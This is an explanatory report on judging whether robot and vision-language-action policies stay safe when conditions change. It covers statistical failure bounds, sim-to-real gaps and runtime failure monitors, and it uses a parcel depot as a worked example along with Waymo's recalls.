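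Limits can fail even slightly outside the tested range. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) uses trial data to decide when a VLA should refuse to act, and aims to keep safety violations below 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% in ordinary conditions and 3.8% to 4.4% under three shifts. It rose to 8.7% under a fourth shift, where the disturbance was stronger than any in the data used to set the threshold.

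The depot can at least measure u without running the robot. Staff could photograph a few hundred cages in early December and count how many are more cluttered than those in the trials. The depot can then test those conditions or exclude them from the ODD.

### Distances measured on a few features

The distance between the distributions of conditions in two seasons is hard to measure directly, because a condition includes every parcel, person and shadow. Measuring it only on clutter, mobility and planning horizon is easier, but gives a lower bound that may be far below the full distance.

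Suppose clutter, traffic and job length are identical in June and December, but cartons of bottles go from 10% of parcels to 40%. The robot drops 2% of other parcels and 20% of cartons of bottles. The distance measured on the three features is zero, so the calculation implies that the failure rate can't change, but it rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. A distance that included the parcels' contents would be 0.3, and the limit based on it would hold.

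The shortcut is valid if failure depends on the conditions only through the chosen features. Two cages with the same clutter, traffic and job length must then have the same chance of failure, whatever else differs, and that chance must be the same in both seasons. The depot can check this in its own records. If cages that match on all three features fail twice as often on the evening shift, something the features leave out is affecting the robot. Finding no such difference is weaker evidence for the shortcut than a difference would be against it, since a missing factor may not have varied in June.

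Grouping values causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the depot records clutter only as "up to two neighbours" or "three or more", its data won't show a change from three neighbours to eight.

Adding features brings the measured distance closer to the full distance, but it also raises the limit on the failure rate. With enough features, every day differs from every other, so the distance approaches 1 and the limit approaches 100%. An assessor must therefore choose between a low figure that depends on a strong assumption and a safer one that may be too high to be useful. Reporting the assumption next to the figure lets a buyer judge the assumption.

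### When simulation differs from reality

Vincent and colleagues also calculate upper limits on the real failure rate that allow for a stated gap between simulation and reality. If the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the limit is the binomial limit from simulation plus α. After 3,000 simulated rollouts without a failure, the binomial limit is 0.1%. If α is 5 percentage points, the limit on the real rate is 5.1%, and ten times as many simulations would lower it only to about 5.0%.

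The method assumes that the simulated rollouts are independent and that α is large enough to cover errors in both the physics and the simulated mix of conditions. An α of 5 points would have been too small for every policy in *SO-101 Bench*, and the worst would have needed 31 points. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α can be hard to specify and suggest basing it on past experience or a comparison of real and simulated runs.

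Measuring the gap between simulation and reality in the conditions the depot cares about takes about as many real trials as bounding the failure rate directly. The depot saves trials if it measures the gap in June and applies it to a simulation of December. This is valid only if the simulator is at least as accurate in December as in June, and a simulator that models rigid boxes well may model sagging sacks poorly.

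A single number also ignores where the simulator goes wrong. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a gap that depends on the robot's state and the command it receives. They work through these steps:

1. Choose a grid of positions and headings that covers the area, and a finite list of commands.
2. For each combination, run a detailed, random simulator 1,000 times for one short step and compare the average result with a simple mathematical model.
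3. Fit a function that covers the differences, and add margins for sampling error and for points between those on the grid.
4. Design a controller from the simple model that reaches its goal even if every step is off by as much as the function allows.

The new controller was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A controller from the same team's earlier method, which assumed the simulator had no randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in the same test, so its simulated collision rate from that starting point is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

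The formal guarantee is weaker than the test result. It holds with 95.95% confidence, but only for the average path. If half of a robot's runs drift into the racking on the left and half into the racking on the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The method also assumes that the simulator's random variation has a known limit and that small changes in state cause limited changes in motion. Most importantly, Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality.

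Collecting the data took 8.7 hours for a robot whose state consists of three numbers. A grid over everything the depot robot's cameras might show would be impossibly large, so the method is better suited to the base's driving than to a VLA's grasping.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

A depot that already has a safe policy can test a replacement without letting it control the robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents one such test, called Dejavu. Engineers train the new policy in simulation while the old one keeps working, then reweight the old policy's records by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take each recorded action.

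Suppose the old policy passes the packing tables slowly on 80% of trips and quickly on 20%, and has to brake hard on 1% of slow trips and 10% of quick ones, or 2.8% of all trips. The new policy would pass them quickly on 40% of trips. Weighting each slow trip in the records by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each quick one by 0.4/0.2 = 2 gives a hard-braking rate of 4.6%, which is what the new policy would produce, although it has never driven the robot.

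The test uses bets like those in the sequential test to turn the weighted costs into an upper limit. Engineers can therefore check the limit as records arrive and promote the new policy as soon as the limit is low enough. The test also divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the allowance however many updates follow. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

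Here "unsafe" means that the average cost is above the operator's limit. A safe policy can still collide now and then. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The original policy is safe.
- Each step has a known maximum cost.
- The weights have a known maximum. This rules out a new policy that takes actions the old one almost never took.
- Engineers didn't use the current policy's working records to train or choose the new one.
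- Trips are independent, and the site's physics and mix of starting conditions stay fixed.

A poor simulator doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes good candidates rarer and tests longer. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second, deliberately over-optimistic simulator for training. Dejavu stayed within its safety guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods, but each task allowed between 1 and 10 million steps of working data.

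They name the need for data as the main limitation. Long jobs need even more data because a record's weight is the product of the probability ratios for each of its actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 12-skill record has a weight of about 3 and a 40-skill record a weight of about 45. A few records then dominate the result. Many arm policies also generate movements in a way that makes action probabilities take a lot of computation.

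The requirement that conditions stay fixed matters most for the depot. June's records can show that a new policy is safe in June, but by December the floor, the staff and the parcels have changed. The test would then have to start again with December's records, and the old policy may no longer be safe enough to collect them.

### When failures are rare but severe

Two robots can have the same failure rate and the same average loss but very different risks. Suppose each drops one parcel in 100. The first robot's drops always cost £20. The second's usually cost nothing, but one drop in 1,000 injures someone and costs £20,000. Both lose an average of 20 pence per parcel.

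Value at risk is the loss that only a chosen share of outcomes exceeds. At 5%, it is zero for both robots because 99% of grasps cost nothing. But conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes, is £20 for the first robot and £200 for the second when calculated over the worst 0.1% of grasps. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) recommends such tail measures because averages can miss rare, harmful events, while planning for the worst case can leave a robot unable to act.

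Another weakness of value at risk is that the figure for a whole job can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. If each of two stretches of a route has an independent 4% chance of a costly stop, the 5% value at risk of each stretch is zero. But 7.8% of trips over both stretches include a stop, so the 5% value at risk of the whole trip is above zero. Conditional value at risk never has this problem.

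Value at risk is easier to bound from trials, however. With 299 independent rollouts, the method of Vincent and colleagues gives 95% confidence that the largest observed loss is at least as high as the loss that only 1% of rollouts exceed. The calculation needs no assumption about how bad a loss can be, because value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond that point.

To put an upper limit on the average loss, or on conditional value at risk (the average over the worst cases), the assessor needs to know the maximum loss or make some other assumption about extreme losses. Otherwise, a loss too rare to appear in the trials could be large enough to exceed any limit. After 300 grasps without a drop, the failure rate could still be 1%, and every drop could be the worst kind. If the worst drop costs £20,000, the limit on the average loss over the worst 0.1% of grasps is therefore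 also £20,000.

The depot could lower that limit to £2,000 by completing 30,000 grasps without a drop, assuming the grasps were independent and conditions stayed the same. It could get the same limit without more trials by restricting carton weight, lift height and who may stand nearby, so that the worst drop costs £2,000. As long as the depot kept enforcing the restrictions, that limit would still hold in December, even if the robot dropped far more parcels.

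## How can a robot detect during operation that conditions have changed?

A robot can detect a change by comparing what it senses, plans or achieves with records of runs that went well. In tests on five tasks, one of the more accurate runtime monitors caught 92% of failures but raised an alarm in about a third of the runs that succeeded. The statistical guarantees behind such monitors limit false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm helps only if the robot has a safe response, and stopping isn't always safe.

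### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Example in the depot | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A cage looks unlike any cage in June | Hidden changes, such as wine in a carton that used to hold jumpers |
| The policy's own uncertainty | The policy proposes many different grips for one parcel | Confident mistakes |
| Consistency of planned actions over time | The robot plans to pass a pallet on the left, then the right, then the left | A steady plan to do the wrong thing |
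| Progress on the task | After two minutes the cage is as full as before | Fast failures, such as a dropped carton |
| Results across many runs | Missed grasps rise from 2% to 6% | Trouble that hasn't yet caused any failures |

Monitors of inputs and uncertainty take little compute to run, and *RAFAIL* (2026) notes that they can be trained on successful runs alone. *RAFAIL*'s monitor discards most of the image and tracks the relationships between objects that matter to the task. A vision-language model picks and weights those relationships in advance, so it adds no delay while the robot works.

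A depot that buys a closed system may not be able to see the actions the policy considers, but it can still monitor progress and results with only a camera, a barcode reader or a log.

### Results that break a guarantee

Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a policy with a proven limit on its average cost in the training conditions. Cost runs from 0 to 1, and could be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. If the cost during operation is clearly above the limit, conditions have probably changed in a way that matters to the task.

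The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with high probability and allows a margin of error. The method works as follows:

1. Before looking at the training data, choose a probability distribution over candidate policies, called the prior.
2. Train on m example environments, which shifts the distribution towards policies that do well.
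3. Draw one policy from the new distribution and keep it fixed.
4. With probability 1 − δ, the policy's average cost in environments of the same kind is at most

average training cost + √( [D + ln(16√m / δ³)] / 2m )

D measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. A large D widens the margin, because a policy that changed a lot may have overfitted its training examples. At 99% confidence, the margin is at least 0.03 with 10,000 environments and at least 0.14 with 500. Farid and colleagues report a limit of 0.10 for a simulated arm trained on 500 mugs, so they presumably used a tighter version of the formula.

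Suppose the depot has a policy with a limit of 0.10, and it fails in 12 of its first 40 runs in December, a cost of 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to stray from its true value. The probability of a result at least this bad, if the true cost were still within the limit, is at most

exp(−2nτ²)

where τ is the excess over the limit. Here that is exp(−2 × 40 × 0.2²) = exp(−3.2), or about 0.04. Adding the 1% chance that the limit itself is wrong brings the risk of a false alarm to about 5%.

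Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For pass-or-fail results, the exact binomial calculation gives a probability of about 0.0004, and eight failures in 40 would trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded results, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle. At the 5% level, it needs six runs to detect an excess of 0.5, 38 for 0.2 and 150 for 0.1.

In the grasping test, the method raised an alarm within five attempts when bowls replaced the mugs. In a drone simulation, Farid and colleagues changed the layout of obstacles in a way that barely affected the drone's performance. Two monitors that measure novelty from the policy's output scores flagged 96% and 51% of the ten-run batches, while their method flagged 0.1%. It also detected a strong wind from a fan in ten flights of a real drone, although the drone's depth images can't show wind. But ten real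 flights through narrower gaps between obstacles weren't enough to trigger the alarm, which shows that the method responds slowly to moderate shifts.

A depot without a PAC-Bayes guarantee could use the binomial limit from its June trials in the same way. If it recalculates after every run, it needs a sequential test like the one by Snyder and colleagues.

The main drawback is that the robot has to fail first. That is acceptable for missed grasps, which are frequent and do little harm, but less so for collisions. If collisions rise from one in 10,000 trips to one in 1,000, the depot can expect about three in 3,000 trips, and at least two must happen before the exact test gives a clear signal.

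### Unfamiliar scenes and undecided actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (October 2025) introduced FIPER, a method that aims to warn before a run fails. FIPER raises an alarm only when it detects two signs of trouble at once.

The first sign is a series of unfamiliar observations. FIPER detects these with two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately on unfamiliar observations, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty. Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the image rather than the image itself, which filters out some details that don't affect the policy.

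The second sign is that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy for the same observation and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the movements are spread more evenly over more places. Suppose 16 of 32 sampled movements pass an obstacle on the left and 16 on the right. The movements differ greatly, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the policy has two clear options. If the 32 movements were spread evenly over 16 places, the entropy would be 4 bits.

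The paper tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. Its authors created unfamiliar conditions by changing the objects' sizes, shapes or positions.

| Task | Success, familiar conditions | Success, unfamiliar conditions | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 89% | 57% | 75% | 57% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 60% | 36% | 84% | 62% |
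| Pushing a T-shape (simulated) | 40% | 29% | 98% | 44% |
| Folding a rope (real) | not tested | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | not tested | 67% | 100% | 93% |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures, while 65% of successful runs passed without an alarm. Its alarm came, on average, 30% of the way through the time allowed. A monitor that measured only how far observations were from familiar ones caught 99% of failures, but only 24% of successful runs passed without an alarm. The perfect scores on the real tasks come from only 20 runs each.

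More than half of the unfamiliar sorting runs succeeded, so stopping all of them would have interrupted more successes than failures. Raising an alarm on either warning sign, instead of requiring both, caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. Stricter thresholds caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes, with the alarm coming 47% of the way through the run.

One change in the rope test became visible to the robot only partway through the run. Twisting the rope along its length affected how it bent, so it sprang back after the robot laid it down. Similarly, a monitor in the depot might detect wine in a carton once the carton starts to tilt, but the robot would already be lifting it.

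Most alarms may be false even when a monitor catches most failures. Suppose 100 of a depot's 1,000 jobs would fail. With FIPER's average results, the depot would get 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones. If only 20 would fail, it would get about 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary conditions, because most of FIPER's test runs had altered objects. Each policy in the tests had learned only one task, so the figures may not apply to a VLA that handles many.

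### How to set the alarm threshold

Both FIPER and Sentinel, described below, can set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses the scores from past successful runs:

1. Run the robot in normal conditions until it has M successful runs.
2. Record the highest monitor score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate δ and multiply M + 1 by 1 − δ, rounding up. The score in that position is the threshold.
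4. Raise an alarm whenever the score of a new run exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as M earlier successful runs, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the M + 1 positions among their highest scores. With 50 earlier runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. Five of the 51 positions are above it, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

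With ten calibration runs, the strictest threshold is the highest of the ten scores. A new run exceeds it with probability 1/11, so the lowest false-alarm rate that the method can guarantee is about 9%. Guaranteeing 5% takes 19 runs, and 1% takes 99. The real-robot tests of FIPER and Sentinel used ten calibration runs each. Sentinel's threshold was meant to give a 5% rate, which ten runs can't guarantee.

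The 9% is also an average over all the sets of ten runs that engineers might have collected. One set in nine would give a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 20%.

The false-alarm rate applies to each use of the monitor. If the depot robot restarts the monitor for every skill and false alarms are independent, a 9% rate would interrupt 98% of 40-skill jobs at least once, and a 1% rate would interrupt a third of them.

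The guarantee on false alarms does not limit missed failures. An alarm that never sounds satisfies the guarantee, because its false-alarm rate is zero. Limiting missed failures would require a sample of failed runs that resemble future failures.

The guarantee on false alarms also covers only successful runs in conditions like those of the calibration runs. In December, the robot may succeed in cages that look unfamiliar, and the alarm could sound far more often than planned. The guarantee doesn't apply to FIPER's results in the table above, because they use a more sensitive threshold calculated separately for each moment of the run.

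### Plans that keep changing and tasks that stall

Agia's March 2026 dissertation presents Sentinel, which splits failures into two kinds and uses a separate detector for each. In the first, the robot behaves erratically, which can quickly lead to a collision. In the second, it moves smoothly but makes no progress on the task, for example because it has stalled or put an object in the wrong place.

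STAC, the detector for erratic behaviour, checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out four and then plans again. The last 12 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two distributions of overlapping actions. Comparing single plans would be misleading, because a policy may sensibly switch between two good options. STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold.

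The other detector sends a vision-language model a video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model classifies the run as fine or failing. It needs the video, because in one test with only a single image, it classified every successful run as a failure.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of erratic failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar images flagged every run with an altered box, although the policy succeeded in 41% of them. STAC detected only 44% of failures that mainly involved a lack of progress. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the share of successful runs with false alarms by 7 percentage points.

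Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. STAC caught eight of ten failures and the vision-language model nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as a quarter.

STAC did worse in the FIPER tests, catching 52% of failures on average and only 9% in block sorting, where the robot can push the blocks in several equally good ways. When a policy settles on one of these, its plan changes sharply even in a successful run. Those changes raise the alarm threshold, so an erratic run no longer stands out. The paper was comparing STAC with its own method, but it used code that STAC's developers had released. A depot should therefore expect consistency checks to work better for tasks with one obvious next step than for choosing among 20 parcels.

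### A model that forecasts the robot's movement

A driving robot can also compare its movement with a forecast. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj et al., 2025) presents ODiSAR, which does this with a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a machine and predicts its behaviour. The twin learns from recordings of normal operation. It forecasts the robot's next positions from its recent ones, and a second part of the network tries to reproduce that forecast. The reproduction is accurate when the robot moves normally but poor when it doesn't.

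ODiSAR also repeats each forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the forecasts vary. The reproduction error and this variation each have a threshold, such as three standard deviations above the normal average. A large error marks the movement as abnormal, and a large variation marks that judgement as uncertain. Isaku and colleagues suggest that uncertain cases could go to a person and confident alarms trigger an immediate response. ODiSAR lists which measurements look most abnormal, which could help staff find the fault.

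Researchers tested ODiSAR, a method for detecting abnormal robot movement, on a wheeled robot from PAL Robotics in a simulated office. For 80 seconds, they added random noise to the odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own movement. ODiSAR had an AUC of 96.5% for telling normal movement from abnormal, about the same as comparing its forecast with the actual movement. It did better at the thresholds used, with an F1 score of 89% compared with 84%. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of abnormal periods caught. The test shows how well ODiSAR recognises a fault that is already under way, because no forecast can anticipate random noise before it starts.

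ODiSAR was also overconfident. It labelled 51% of periods confidently abnormal, 49% confidently normal and none uncertain, although some of these labels were wrong. A rule that sent uncertain periods to a person would therefore have sent none.

Isaku and colleagues found it hard, and possibly unsafe, to create faults on a physical robot. They suggest changing the surroundings instead, for instance by making the floor oily or sandy. The depot could close an aisle, wet the floor and drive the robot through with dummy loads. Even a good digital twin of the robot's base would detect wheel slip but not an overfull cage.

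### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Mahato and Ren argued in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (June 2026) that novelty alone is the wrong target for a robot monitor, because an unusual view may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure. Zhang and colleagues made the same case in October and said that novelty alarms lead people to take over from robots that don't need help. *PREFAIL* (2026), which studies lifting and placing, adds that existing novelty monitors tend to flag runs as failures too early.

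Mahato and Ren looked for signs of failure inside the OpenVLA policy by recording the activity of one of its internal layers at each step of five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They trained a simple classifier on the recorded activity to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. A monitor that measured how much the policy's actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than chance.

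The test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training runs, so the high score doesn't show that the classifier can predict failures in new runs. When the camera image shifted instead, the AUC fell to 0.689. The classifier also averaged 3.32 warnings per run with unaltered images. Some of these may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 such runs. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of individual steps, or 15 in a 300-step run, would exceed it. A threshold based on the highest score in each run would give fewer warnings but probably miss more failures.

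Another of their results also supports the argument, but it is suspiciously strong. The policy had no failures in 100 runs with altered colours, compared with 43 with unaltered images. A colour change is unlikely to help a policy that much, so the result may be due to an experimental error.

The argument is convincing for deciding whether to interrupt a run. But an assessor also needs to know whether the evidence from June still applies, and novelty is relevant to that even if every run succeeds. A novelty monitor can count the December cages that the June limit on the failure rate doesn't cover while the robot keeps working.

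An unfamiliar scene can also justify a precaution when a failure could injure someone, because a monitor that detects only signs of failure may trigger too late. The precaution should be one that interferes little with the robot's work, such as keeping the carton below knee height, since most unfamiliar scenes may be harmless.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a safe fallback if the robot can stay where it is without endangering anyone, which depends on what it is doing when the alarm sounds.

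| Situation in the depot | If the robot stops where it is | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving empty in a wide aisle | Safe | Stop |
| Driving in a narrow aisle | It blocks the way, and people may squeeze past or step into a vehicle lane | Creep to the nearest marked bay |
| Holding a carton inside the cage | Safe for a short time, but the grip may weaken | Lower the carton onto the parcels below and let go |
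| Holding a carton 1.5 m above the floor | The carton may fall on someone | Sound a warning, then lower it slowly |
| A person's arm is in the cage | Usually safest, because any movement could trap the arm | Hold still until the arm is out |

The alarm means the policy may no longer be reliable, so the policy should not control the fallback. A scripted movement with a force limit is safer. Engineers have to test the script in difficult conditions too, since a movement that sets a carton down gently in a half-empty cage might push it over the side of a full one. The certified scanner must keep working and be able to stop the robot throughout the fallback.

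A fallback also takes time to carry out. If lowering a carton takes four seconds, an alarm two seconds before the grip fails comes too late. Sentinel's vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to reply, in which time a robot driving at 1.5 m/s covers 21 m. Agia accepts the delay because a robot that is just making no progress rarely needs an urgent response. A depot that uses a slow model as its only monitor would get no timely warning of a slipping grip or an approaching collision.

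### Asking a person

When a robot can wait safely, it can ask for help. Often it needs only a short answer. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, describe a robot that asks an expert which familiar object an unfamiliar one corresponds to. In their example, the robot has learned to pick up pens and markers and put them in a cup, and then sees a pencil. It proceeds as follows:

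1. It compares the current image with its training images and finds that it is unfamiliar.
2. It asks an expert, who replies that pencils match pens.
3. It finds training images in which its arm was in a similar position and a pen was where the pencil is now.
4. It checks whether those images lead to the same action. If they still suggest different actions, it asks for a more precise answer.
5. It gives the policy the internal summary of the matching images in place of the current one, and carries out the resulting action.

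Gupta and colleagues report that a fairly small number of answers substantially improved a real arm's success with new kinds of object. The approach requires the right behaviour to be in the training data already, and they assume that only the objects and the background colour have changed. At the depot, a worker could tell the robot to treat a padded envelope as a soft sack, but no answer would help with a cage so full that none of June's movements fit.

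### What frequent alarms cost

A depot can calculate when an alarm is worth raising. Suppose each alarm takes a worker two minutes, which costs 50p at £15 an hour, and the worker always prevents the failure. If a dropped item costs £20, the alarm is worth raising when the chance of a drop is above 2.5%. If the failure would injure someone and cost £20,000, the threshold falls to 0.0025%. A depot that uses one threshold for both will either interrupt low-risk work far too often or miss warnings about dangerous work.

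Alarms can also outnumber what staff can handle. If a site runs 300 jobs a day with 40 skills each, its robots execute 12,000 skills a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% per skill would produce 120 false alarms a day, which take four hours to check at two minutes each. The 9% rate from ten calibration runs would produce nearly 1,100, which take 36 hours.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggests that earlier warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery or on an assembly line shared with people. In logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm, it recommends scoring a longer period before raising an alarm. The depot handles both heavy cartons near the walkway and light parcels behind a barrier, so it could use earlier warnings for the cartons and a longer scoring period for the parcels.

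The robot could also match its response to the strength of the warning. After a weak warning, it could slow down and keep its load low, which would take a few extra seconds but no one's attention. It would call a worker only after a strong warning.

### How to test a monitor

Mahato and Ren recommend testing a monitor on runs with new starting positions, setting its threshold on separate data, and measuring false alarms, missed failures and how much usable warning it gives. The depot can measure false alarms by running the monitor for a week and recording each alarm without acting on it. If the robot finishes the job anyway, the alarm was false. The trial also shows how many seconds pass between a correct alarm and the failure.

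Missed failures are harder to measure, because a reliable robot rarely fails. The depot can stage failures with dummy loads, such as cartons with weak bases, greased tape or sliding weights. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent staged failures, its miss rate for failures of that kind is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This figure doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to stage, so each real failure that the monitor misses should become a new staged test.

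## What has happened after deployment, and how is an assessment kept valid?

Some robots and driverless cars have failed in the field because they met conditions their makers had not prepared them for. Other failures came from a software release or from an existing design fault that new conditions exposed. An assessment covers one site, one software version and one set of settings. To keep it valid, the operator has to notice when any of these changes and repeat the trials that the change affects.

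### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The problem came back after each attempt to fix it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned works in Phoenix six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to deal with closures |
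| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Narrowed the cars' operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Tightened the limits on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo described the spring entries in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the autumn figures from a later recall of 4,488 cars. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article on the same recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the changes to the operating limits. Waymo reported no collisions or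 injuries from the autumn entries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the latest incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

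Distribution shift explains these failures only in part. In its July filing, Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the works, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failure to recognise a closure could be distribution shift if the training data held few closures laid out that way, but Waymo doesn't describe its data. A wrong priority is a design fault that could send a car through the cones even when the closure looks familiar. By October, Waymo also had 13 earlier entries to learn from, so an incomplete fix explains the autumn failures better than unforeseen conditions do.

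Of the 24 entries in the table, 18 happened on four days, because one closure can affect every car that takes the same road. An assessor should therefore count closures as well as cars when judging how much evidence there is. If ten depot robots share a policy and the manager moves a rack, all ten may make the same mistake that afternoon. After the first mistake, the depot should stop the others from using that aisle.

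Narrowing the operating limits didn't solve the problem immediately, since three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. A company can put planned roadworks on a map, but the car has to detect an unplanned closure. If it doesn't, a rule against entering closures can fail for the same reason as the driving software.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with floods. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

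### An 82% reduction in injury crashes

Waymo reports that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The rates were 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common.

This record is compatible with California's ban, because a system can be very safe on average and still be dangerous in one condition that its operator permits. Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets, and the human figures also exclude freeways. The analysis ends in June and counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything does not affect the total.

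The size of the reduction also depends on how often the human drivers crash. Waymo's reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although its own crash rate was slightly higher in San Francisco. Human drivers there had more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. If a supplier says its robot is 80% safer than the staff at one depot, the figure may not hold at a depot with more careful staff.

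Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics, but one bad release would barely change the pooled result. A release that doubled the injury-crash rate for 10 million miles would add about seven crashes to roughly 180, and the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point. Waymo also approves each release through a separate safety process.

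In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics calls comparisons between autonomous driving and industrial robots "rather misleading", mostly because of differences in markets, training data and customers' appetite for risk. Warehouses are also more orderly than streets and change more slowly. Waymo's crash rate is therefore a poor guide to how a depot robot will perform. How Waymo's fixes failed is more relevant, because a depot also has to decide when a supplier's repair is good enough.

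### Faults in the software

Some of Waymo's failures began with the software, while the roads stayed much the same. In autumn 2025, its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 until a fix that November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links it to a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. When a car had stopped for a bus, the software could classify it as being in the bus's way and move it off. The return to school in August may have exposed the fault by putting more buses on the road, but the buses operated as usual.

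Waymo's fix for its school bus violations may not have worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run, so the number of buses the cars encountered would be more informative than the number of months without a citation.

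Another fault involved memory. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction cleared, the car drove on without a signal to proceed and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that the software didn't retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. This fault could occur even if nothing in the scene was unusual. A depot can test for the same weakness by having someone signal the robot to stop and then rolling a cage between them.

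### A full bin and an overruled computer

*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) cites a report in the newsletter Robotics Insider on a November trial by AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. Six robots worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and handled 1,730 tasks. Four finished, one walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around, and one couldn't manage shelf-stocking.

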